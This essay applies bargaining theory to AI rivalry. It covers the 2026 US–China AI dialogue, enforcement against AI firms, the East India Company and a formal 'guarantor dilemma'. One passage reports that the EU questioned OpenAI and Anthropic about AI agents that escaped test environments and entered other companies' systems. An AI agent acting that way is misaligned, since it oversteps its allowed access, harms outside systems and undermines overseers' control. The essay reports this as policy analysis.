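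The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the power shifts big enough to cause wars usually come from deliberate arming. If a rival can see the arming begin, the threat of an attack may be enough to stop it. War is likelier when the rival has to guess, as the United States did before it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but not the model that runs in it. A state would also struggle to prove its strength in AI-assisted hacking, because doing so would reveal the weaknesses it planned to exploit and the other side would repair them. Japan faced the same difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904.

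Fearon's example assumes that the rising side keeps its advantage forever. AI might make that assumption realistic if a leading state can use its systems to build better ones faster than anyone else. If the lead instead lasts for a single period and the odds then return to even, with the rising side still setting the terms, the largest peaceful shift grows from 0.57 to 0.74. Above that level, even a short lead is dangerous because the leader has a motive to use it before it fades. At 0.8, fighting during its one good period is worth 7 to the leader. Peace can give it at most 6.4, which is that period's whole yield plus 0.9 × 6 for the periods after it. The other side can foresee this and attacks beforehand.

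AI might also give an advantage to whichever side strikes first, for instance if a cyberattack could blind the other side's defences. The two sides' war costs in the example add up to a fifth of the prize. If a state's chance of winning is more than 0.2 higher when it attacks first than when its rival does, no division of the prize is stable, even if power is not otherwise shifting. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often rules out a stable division by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking, yet their countries had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other disputes harder to settle.

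Powell's analysis of strategic territory bears on the trade in AI chips, because selling chips to a rival strengthens it, as ceding such territory does. He reports Fearon's result that if each concession changes the odds of winning a war only a little, the parties keep making concessions and never fight. War becomes a risk when one more piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds a great deal. Governments can allow chip sales in any quantity, so they could in principle adjust them gradually. Gradual sales would not help if a certain amount of computing power opened up a decisive new capability.

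### Higher stakes and the pressure to settle

One objection is that a more dangerous contest gives both sides more reason to settle. This holds in the example if the greater danger raises the cost of war. If war costs each side 4 instead of 1, fighting now is worth only 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 to the declining side, and it can get 1 by accepting today's yield. The shift from 0.5 to 0.8 then no longer causes a war, even though the rising side will take everything afterwards. If the declining side sets the terms, a war cost of about 1.2 is enough to prevent war.

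A larger prize, by contrast, slightly reduces the largest peaceful shift. If the prize doubles and the cost of war stays at 1, the largest peaceful shift falls to about 0.56, because war now destroys a smaller fraction of what the winner gets. Talk of "higher stakes" often confuses a larger prize with a more destructive war. An AI race may raise the prize, in wealth and influence, without making a war any more destructive than a nuclear war already is.

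The early Cold War supports the objection. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorial government. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war themselves. Powell quotes the letter to illustrate a further motive for war, in which a state weighs the expense of permanent deterrence against that of removing the threat. The Soviet arsenal kept growing, and the United States did not attack. This was one of the largest shifts of military power in history, and it passed without a war in good part because of the damage a war was likely to do.

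The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the same restraint applies to them now. It would weaken if a lead in AI let one side find and disable the other's nuclear forces, because a war would then do the attacker much less harm. The restraint is also weaker against acts short of war, such as sabotage of a rival's data centres. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle, but only while they both believe that a war would be ruinous for whoever started it.

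### The American–Chinese dialogue of 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed that their governments would hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. At talks before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Alina Maria Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

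Each side published its own text. The ChinaTechNews report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely but use different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

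The published terms left out most of what a party would need to complain of a breach. The White House did not define an incident. Ben Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was also unclear what each side would have to notify the other about. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

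Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries a looser version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its written account. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more, but it rests on Bessent's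 description of the talks.

Neither government has announced a means of enforcing any of this. The September texts and the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention no inspections, no one to judge breaches and no penalties.

The incident channel could still be useful without them. If an AI system in one country attacked a hospital network in the other without orders, both governments would want to establish quickly that it was an accident. Their interests would coincide on that point, whereas Fearon's argument that words carry no information when saying them requires no sacrifice applies to bargaining, where each side gains by misleading the other. But a government that had ordered the attack could also use the channel to call it an accident. A warning would be more convincing if the government made some sacrifice to support it, such as handing over the system's records or proving that its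 operators had shut it down. Governments can also refuse to use a channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The understanding on military decisions is partly self-enforcing, since neither leader wants his own machines to start a war by mistake. But a promise to keep a human in the decision is very hard to check from outside, and deciding more slowly could lose a battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army was seeking to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Less than a week after the September summit, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

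In Fearon's and Powell's models, a shift in power causes the war, and nothing in the dialogue limits such a shift. Bessent said in his interview that the agreement on human control had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Timothy Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If a lead in AI changes the odds in a war, the restrictions widen the shift from China's point of view, while the United States sees them as preventing one because it fears that China will catch up. Each government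 can therefore see itself as the declining side, and would have to rely on the other's promises about what it will do once it is stronger.

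## Whether rival AI firms already have a guarantor

No authority can make the United States or China keep its promises to the other, but American AI companies all answer to American courts. If Google agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power and then refused, Anthropic could sue. A court could award damages, and if Google still would not pay, marshals could seize its property. Rival AI firms already sue each other. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets by hiring away xAI's staff. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

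Firms in the same country do not face one another in anarchy, because courts can enforce agreements between them, such as a promise to deliver chips. But the courts may not be able to restrain a race between them, because a judge can enforce limits on dangerous AI only if they are in a law or a valid contract.

### What binds the firms and what only asks

On paper the EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act covers American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU.

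The Commission has so far used the mildest of these powers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

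In the United States, the states have written the laws for frontier models, the most capable ones. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, wherever their headquarters, if the model is developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney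 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. So the law will work mainly by making companies disclose information that other authorities, insurers and people harmed by a model can use against them. An Illinois law that takes effect on the same day has similar requirements and also requires independent audits.

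Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so federal officials are relying on older ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic information demands, each more than 50 pages long, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had taken no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Eight states have separately sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT harms minors.

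The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It first obtains an order telling the company how to behave, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaches it. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaching a 2012 order. Anthropic warned investors in its October application to sell shares to the public that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

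The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models during training and use, keep an internal team to test that monitoring, and hire outside auditors. A committee of independent directors will read the audits and make sure the company fixes any faults. No public body can enforce the Accord and it sets no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

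A signatory that skipped its audits might still face action from the FTC, which has often treated a broken public promise as deception, such as when a company ignores its own privacy policy. But a promise has to be precise before anyone can prove a breach, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports doubts about how clear and strict the Accord's controls are.

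Since October the federal government has added pressure but no binding rules. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up to coordinate AI policy, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Their first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

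The federal government and the states also disagree about which of them should enforce the rules. Congress could override the state laws but has not, so in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. After xAI and the department both sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it before any judge had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it, outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws survive. Her party, the Democrats, takes control of both houses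 in January.

### Agreements that courts may refuse to enforce

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a contract to train no model above a certain size for a year. If the contract were lawful, each firm could rely on a court to hold the others to it. But it may well be unlawful, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts generally condemn agreements to limit output whatever their motives. A company that violates the act risks criminal fines of up to $100 million, and anyone it harms can sue for three times their loss. If the contract were illegal, the other firms could not get a court to enforce it against one that broke it.

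Rivals that agree not to compete may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' association whose members had agreed not to bid against one another on price. The association argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh the argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Experience gives courts some reason to distrust such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled.

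Firms have more freedom to agree on technical standards and to share information about hazards, and a court might regard a cap on training as a safety standard. The president could also remove the doubt by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among the companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used the act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress could instead impose the same pause on every developer, and the firms would then need no agreement. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, may be slow to support either course, because he has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", Baker Botts reports.

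American and Chinese firms share no government. For ordinary trade, the New York Convention of 1958 is a partial substitute. Both countries have joined it, and it requires their courts to enforce awards made by private arbitrators in other countries. A Chinese supplier that wins an arbitration in Singapore can ask an American court to enforce the award. But a court may refuse if the award conflicts with its own country's public policy. If DeepSeek promised OpenAI to stop training and Beijing wanted the work to continue, a Chinese court would probably not enforce the promise. Enforcement of a similar promise by OpenAI would be just as doubtful if Washington wanted OpenAI to keep training. Such agreements therefore depend on relations between the two governments.

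The EU can apply one set of rules to both firms, but its strongest threat is to shut them out of its market. That threat is weak against a company that sells little in Europe or keeps its most powerful model for its own use.

### How a firm could outgrow its government

A government can lose its hold on a firm without any change in the law if it comes to depend on that firm. If a country's hospitals, tax office and air defences all ran on one company's models, an order to switch them off would hurt the government at least as much as the company, and the company would know it. Banking offers a precedent. In 2013 the American attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might damage the whole economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute, but his original reason would apply equally to a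 company whose AI the economy ran on.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, and rates this kind of dependence as difficult to reverse. Barnett would prefer to ban the training of more dangerous systems but let people keep using existing ones, because that would be cheaper to impose. A government can also spread its business among several suppliers, as long as they offer models of similar quality. A firm with a long lead would therefore be much harder to discipline than any firm is today.

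Governments may also lose the expertise to inspect what they regulate. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. American aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and did not understand how a new flight-control system worked before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Barnett recommends that governments require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and suggests stationing inspectors inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American reactors. The inspectors would have to understand the models, and AI companies can pay people with that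 expertise far more than governments can.

The third danger is capture, in which the officials who police a firm come to serve its interests. The evidence about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is disputed. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let it sell a restricted chip to approved Chinese customers. The New York Times reported that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also records that Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November. It adds that Democrats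 have promised investigations in the new Congress, so even if Nvidia did win over one department, it has not won over the legislature. Barnett classes company influence as reversible, although he expects AI companies to use their own systems to sway the public.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the hardest historical case because it had an army. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and later monarchs let it raise troops and make war. It defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and in 1765 gained the right to collect the province's taxes, which paid for more soldiers. Its forces grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to 115,000 in 1782 and more than 150,000 in 1805, most of them Indians under British officers. Britain's own army had roughly 40,000 men when war with France began in 1793.

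By then the British government depended on the Company and was partly captured by it. From 1767 the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year. Many members of Parliament owned Company shares, and men who had grown rich in India bought seats in the Commons. Ministers also knew little about what the Company was doing, since a letter from Calcutta took around six months to arrive. A famine killed perhaps millions of people in Bengal in 1769–70 while the Company went on collecting taxes, but Parliament stepped in only after the Company ran out of money in 1772 and asked for a loan.

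Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million and attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 installed a governor-general and council, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about government and war. A bill to put the Company under commissioners passed the Commons in 1783, but George III had it defeated in the Lords. The next year another act created a Board of Control, through which ministers supervised the Company's civil, military and tax affairs. In 1788, when the directors refused to pay for royal regiments that the government was sending to India, Parliament passed a law to make them pay.

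The Company's army did set some limits. In the mid-1790s its officers in Bengal came close to mutiny over a plan to merge them into the king's forces, and the government backed down. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on Indian trade in 1813, except for tea, and barred it from all trade from 1834. In 1857 much of the Bengal army rebelled, and in 1858 the Crown took over the Company's territory and troops.

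Parliament succeeded because the Company was vulnerable in London, where its soldiers in Bengal could not protect it. Its directors, shareholders and warehouses were within reach of English courts, its ships needed the Royal Navy's protection, and its charter lapsed every twenty years unless Parliament renewed it. An AI firm has no soldiers, and most of its main data centres are in its home country. By Barnett's account, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a government that seized the largest data centres could stop a firm from training another.

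Seizure would do less about the models a firm had already trained, since each can run on a few chips and nobody has found a way to prove that every copy is gone. An American firm's corporate charter also doesn't expire, so there is no fixed date when the firm must ask Congress to renew its powers. After the Regulating Act, Parliament needed 85 years to take over the Company's army. It could move that slowly because the Company's forces were half a world away and never threatened Britain.

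## The guarantor dilemma, premise by premise

Parliament was strong enough in London to discipline the East India Company, but nobody could discipline Parliament. In 1773, the year it passed the Regulating Act, Parliament also helped the Company by letting it ship tea directly to the American colonies, where the tea still carried a tax the colonists had not voted for. The colonists had no court above Parliament to appeal to, and two years later they were at war with Britain.

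The guarantor dilemma turns their complaint into a general argument with four premises:

1. The rivals' bargain is not self-enforcing.
2. An enforcer must be able to defeat any party that breaks the bargain.
3. Whoever can do that can also dictate to the parties.
4. Nothing above the enforcer binds it.

If all four premises hold, either nobody enforces the bargain or a new concentrated power does. In the second case, the parties would have to fear usurpation, meaning that the guarantor uses its enforcement power for ends they did not authorize.

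The weakest step is the inference that a guarantor able to defeat any one party could dictate to all of them. A guarantor that can beat each party separately may still lose to several of them together, so it could in principle be strong enough to enforce a bargain but too weak to rule. Whether such a guarantor is possible in a given case depends on how many parties there are, how unequal they are and who would side with whom.

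### Four views of the strong enforcer

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that nothing can bind the enforcer. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that if a sovereign were subject to the law, somebody would need the power to judge and punish him. That judge would then be the real sovereign and would need a judge of his own, "and so continually without end". Hobbes concluded that the chain has to stop at someone whom nobody can judge. He accepted this because he thought that even a bad sovereign did less harm than civil war. He also held that people who have set up a sovereign cannot lawfully agree to obey someone else without the sovereign's permission, so the parties to a bargain could not lawfully replace a guarantor of this kind unless it agreed.

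Hobbes also warned against giving the enforcer too little power. A king who accepts less than he needs to keep the peace will have to take the rest in an emergency. His subjects will see that as an injustice and may rebel, and foreign rulers will be glad to help them, as the Pope helped Thomas Becket against Henry II. An AI authority that began with a few inspectors and claimed emergency powers after the first serious breach would meet the same objection.

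Yet Hobbes did not propose a sovereign over states. He observed that kings face one another like gladiators with their weapons drawn, but that they protect their subjects' work by doing so, which makes the result less miserable than a war among individuals. That reason for tolerating anarchy among states is weaker if one state's lead in AI could let it subdue another's whole population.

John Locke argued in 1689 that an absolute ruler of the kind Hobbes proposed would be worse than no government at all. Under an absolute monarch, the law protects subjects from one another, but nothing protects them from the monarch. People who accept this, he wrote, take care to avoid polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He added that someone at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than someone at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. The separate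 men will rarely all attack the same person.

Locke's comparison fits a citizen better than it fits a rival AI power. The citizen exchanges many weak threats for a strong one, whereas China and the United States already face a strong threat from each other. Each must choose between a rival it knows and a more powerful guarantor that might be fairer. A small country may instead be choosing between several strong threats and one.

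Locke preferred to have an assembly make the laws, with nobody exempt from them. He said the people would judge whether the rulers had betrayed their trust. This ends Hobbes's regress without a higher judge, but only if the people can act together.

Immanuel Kant considered the same problem among states. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that a single power ruling all the others would be worse than many independent states, even though independent states are always close to war. He expected laws to lose their force as a government's territory grew, so that a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He described the peace of despotism as peace "on the graveyard of freedom". He favoured a league of free states with no power to coerce its members, and so accepted that nobody would enforce the bargain.

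Kant named nature as the guarantor of peace. He thought that differences of language and religion keep peoples from merging under one ruler, and that trade gives them a reason to stay at peace. A guarantor of this kind cannot usurp power, but these forces have often failed to prevent war. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's best customers.

The economic version of the dilemma comes from the political scientist Barry Weingast. A government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate what its citizens own. If a manufacturer expects the state to seize a profitable factory, she will not build it, and the state loses the taxes it would have paid. The ruler has a commitment problem too, since he would gain by promising to leave factories alone if people could believe him.

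Weingast's *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995) traces how England and the United States made such promises credible, and credits much of this to federalism. Where local governments have real independence and compete for business, one that mistreats merchants loses them to its neighbours. A member mistreated by a guarantor over all the AI powers would have no other guarantor to move to.

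### How many members can manage without a centre

Weingast later built a formal model of federations with Rui de Figueiredo. Their *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005) examines how a central government can have enough authority to police its members but not enough to take over all public power. The starting point is a group with no central government, a case Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee had analysed in 1987.

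In each period, each of *n* members either contributes 1 to a common project or shirks. The contributions are multiplied by a factor θ > 1, and all members share the proceeds equally, whether or not they contributed. For rival AI powers, a contribution might be a period of restraint that makes everyone safer. If all contribute, each gains θ − 1. If one member shirks, it still collects θ(*n* − 1) ÷ *n* from the others' contributions. The others then stop contributing forever, which is the harshest punishment available to them.

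Members value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, so δ measures their patience. Contributing is worth (θ − 1) ÷ (1 − δ) over time, and shirking is worth θ(*n* − 1) ÷ *n* once. Contributing is at least as good as long as the group is no larger than

*n*\* = θ(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δθ), when δθ is below 1.

If θ is 1.5 and δ is 0.6, the limit is 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6 members. With six members, contributing and shirking are both worth 1.25. A seventh member raises the value of shirking to about 1.29, so cooperation fails. If δ falls to 0.5, the limit is 3. Once δθ reaches 1, cooperation can hold in a group of any size.

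| Benefit factor θ | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | none | none | 2 members | 6 members |
| 1.5 | 3 members | 6 members | no limit | no limit |

So the premise that rivals cannot keep a bargain on their own is false for many bargains. Small groups keep bargains most easily, because each member's contribution noticeably affects its own return. With θ at 1.5, two powers can cooperate even if δ is as low as a third.

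However, a shirker in this game gains only a free ride, and the others can always respond. A breach of an AI agreement might also win a lasting lead. If δ is 0.9, keeping the bargain is worth 5 to each of two powers and an ordinary breach is worth 0.75. The bargain then holds unless the lead is worth more than 4.25, which equals eight and a half periods of cooperation. A modest head start is probably worth less than that, but permanent military superiority could easily be worth more.

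The game also assumes that everyone sees who has shirked. If a state can train a forbidden model in secret, others may not know whom to punish, or may punish an innocent state by mistake. Similar aims would not be enough to save the bargain either. The political scientist Jenna Bednar argues that federations are unstable mainly because their members decide separately, rather than because they want different things.

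### What a centre can enforce and what it can take

A centre changes the game by collecting the contributions, spending them on the common project and fining shirkers. Let *q* be the chance that it catches a shirker and *f* the size of the fine. Since shirking saves 1, members contribute if the expected fine, *q* × *f*, is greater than 1. A centre that catches one shirker in four therefore needs a fine of more than 4.

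The centre also has to find honesty worthwhile. For each contribution it spends *x* on the members and keeps the rest. It could instead keep everything for one period, after which the members would leave. Honesty is worthwhile for the centre only if *x* is no more than δ, and membership is worthwhile only if θ*x* is at least 1. Both conditions can hold only if δθ is at least 1.

Under the same condition, members who can see one another's behaviour need no centre, however many of them there are. Seven members with θ at 1.5 and δ at 0.6 cannot cooperate by themselves, but they can't trust an equally impatient centre either. A centre with no advantage over the members is as tempted to cheat as they are, so it is useful only if it detects breaches they would miss, gets more out of the same contributions or cares more about the future.

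The danger increases if the centre can fine the innocent. Suppose a centre that betrays its members can keep one period's contributions and also fine every member once before they leave. It then gains 1 + *f* from each member instead of 1. With θ at 1.5 and δ at 0.9, the centre does better by staying honest only if the fine is no more than about 2.33, and even then it has to keep a third of every contribution. But the fine must be greater than 1 ÷ *q* to deter shirking, so if the centre catches fewer than about 43 per cent of shirkers, no fine is both large enough to deter them and small enough to keep the centre honest.

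A centre with poor inspectors needs large penalties, and large penalties make it dangerous. This is a serious problem for AI agreements, because software is easier to hide than missiles. Better detection would allow smaller penalties, which would leave the centre with less to gain from betrayal.

De Figueiredo and Weingast also account for the damage a member suffers by leaving, which may come from a war. They assume that powers that make the centre better at providing common goods, such as command of the members' militias, also make it better at punishing secession. With θ at 1.5 and δ at 0.9, a member that can leave freely will do so if the centre spends less than 0.67 of each contribution on the members. If leaving would do the member damage worth 4, it will stay as long as the centre spends at least 0.4, even though at 0.4 it loses from membership in every period. If the damage would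 be 10, it will stay even if the centre spends nothing on the members.

This is why strengthening the centre against shirkers makes encroachment easier. In the model, the members choose how much power to grant, and stop when granting more would lose them as much in bargaining strength as they would gain in common goods. When the centre designs the system, it makes leaving harder and keeps more of the gains. It also takes the most from the members who would find it hardest to leave. An AI authority that the United States or China designed alone would deserve extra suspicion for both reasons.

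A constitution helps by settling in advance what counts as encroachment by the centre, so that members can respond together when it happens. Without that agreement, each member may wait for the others to act. De Figueiredo and Weingast call constitutions "coordinating devices" in this sense. The premise that nothing above the enforcer binds it therefore matters much less, because even if it is true, the members below can still leave the enforcer worse off for betraying them.

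Russia's central government has been both too weak and too strong within one generation. In the early 1990s Tatarstan and several other republics withheld taxes that Moscow claimed, much as the American states had failed to pay Congress. By 2005 Vladimir Putin had ended the direct election of regional governors. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007) argue in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* that an overly strong centre can extract more from the regions, until they gain nothing from the federal bargain.

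### Must an enforcer be able to defeat the parties?

A guarantor can often enforce an agreement without defeating the violator, because it only has to make a breach unprofitable. It can sometimes do this by withholding money, as the EU does. In the earlier example of a rising and a declining state, a believable penalty of just over 2.3 was enough to hold the rising state to a bargain over a prize worth 10.

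A guarantor with less power to punish can also usurp less. If it can impose a loss of 3 on a party, the party will not give up more than 3 to avoid it. The guarantor may repeat the demand, but a party that expects this will start looking for a way out of the arrangement. The dilemma is therefore mild when the gain from breaking the bargain is small, as with fishing quotas, and severe when a breach could win lasting dominance, because only an enormous penalty would deter that.

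If the parties are competing for dominance, the guarantor may need to be able to stop one of them by force. The premise that it must be able to defeat any party is then roughly right, and the remaining question is whether a guarantor that strong could dictate to all of them.

### Five powers and a guarantor

Suppose five powers, A, B, C, D and E, have strengths of 35, 30, 15, 10 and 10. Strengths add up when powers fight together, and the stronger side wins. Real wars are less predictable, but this simplification makes the logic easier to follow.

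A guarantor of strength 50 can defeat any one of the five, including A, but would lose to all of them united, because their combined strength is 100. So it can hold each of them to the bargain without being able to rule them all. The premise that whoever can defeat any party can dictate to the parties is therefore false as it stands.

The guarantor might still win by attacking the powers one at a time while the others watch. If each victory uses up strength equal to half the defeated power's, the guarantor falls from 50 to 32.5 after beating A, to 17.5 after beating B and to 10 after beating C, which leaves it no stronger than D. But if it also takes over that much strength from each loser, it stays at 50 and can defeat all five in turn.

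Athens did something similar in the fifth century BC. It led a league of Greek cities against Persia, and many of the allies chose to pay money instead of supplying ships. Athens spent the money on its own fleet. When Naxos and later Thasos tried to leave, Athens subdued both, and the other allies did not stop it. Together the allies might have been strong enough to do so early on, but every year that they paid, Athens grew stronger relative to them.

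A and B have a combined strength of 65, enough to defeat the guarantor, which has 50. This is a safeguard if the guarantor tries to seize power, and C, D and E could not provide it on their own because they have only 35 between them. But A and B could also agree to break the bargain and divide the gains, and the guarantor could not stop them by itself.

They are still a majority of the five. Locke justified majority rule partly by saying that a body has to move the way "the greater force carries it". Among unequal powers the majority may not be the greater force, so a vote to resist a usurper does not show that resistance would succeed.

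### The safe range

A guarantor has to be stronger than the largest coalition likely to defect and weaker than the coalition that would fight it if it tried to seize power. If each of the five powers would only ever defect alone, and all five would unite against a usurper, the guarantor's strength can safely be anywhere between 35 and 100. If A and B might defect together, the lower limit rises to 65.

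The upper limit falls when a member refuses to resist, and it falls twice as far when that member fights for the guarantor, because the resisting side loses the member's strength and the guarantor gains it.

| Member that does not resist | Upper limit if it stays neutral | Upper limit if it joins the guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| D or E (10) | 90 | 80 |
| C (15) | 85 | 70 |
| B (30) | 70 | 40 |
| A (35) | 65 | 30 |

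A usurper would therefore do best to recruit A, and could offer it a share of the spoils. With A on its side, a guarantor of strength 36 would outweigh the other four members by 71 to 65. The guarantor needs a strength above 35 to hold A to the bargain, so the range is empty even if no two members would ever defect together.

Help for the guarantor reduces the minimum strength it needs. If C, D and E would all fight beside it against A and B, that minimum falls from 65 to 30. In general, the safe range for the guarantor's strength runs from *D* − *H* to *R* − *S*. *D* is the strength of the likely defectors, *H* that of the members who would help the guarantor against them, *R* that of the members who would resist a usurper, and *S* that of the members who would fight for it. When *D* − *H* is at least as large as *R* − *S*, no safe guarantor exists.

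The guarantor's forces also have to come from the members, who become weaker as it becomes stronger. If each of the five hands over the same share of its forces, the guarantor can defeat A once that share passes about 26 per cent, and A and B together once it passes about 39 per cent. At 50 per cent it is as strong as the members' remaining forces combined. These figures assume that the forces obey the guarantor even against their home country. If A's contingent goes home when A defects, the guarantor needs about 54 per cent of each member's forces to defeat A, though such contingents would presumably also leave a guarantor that tried to seize power.

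Better weapons for the members do not solve the problem. Nuclear weapons would help a small power resist a usurper, but they would also help it defy a legitimate judgment. They raise both the most power a guarantor can safely have and the least it needs to enforce its judgments. For the United States and China, they may raise that minimum beyond what any guarantor could reach.

### When the range is empty

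With only two members, a guarantor is safe only if both would resist it. Suppose each has a strength of 50. The guarantor needs more than 50 to restrain either one, so neither could resist it alone. If one stays neutral, no guarantor strength is both sufficient and safe. The same is true when the members are unequal. If their strengths are 60 and 40, the guarantor needs more than 60, so neither could stop it without the other.

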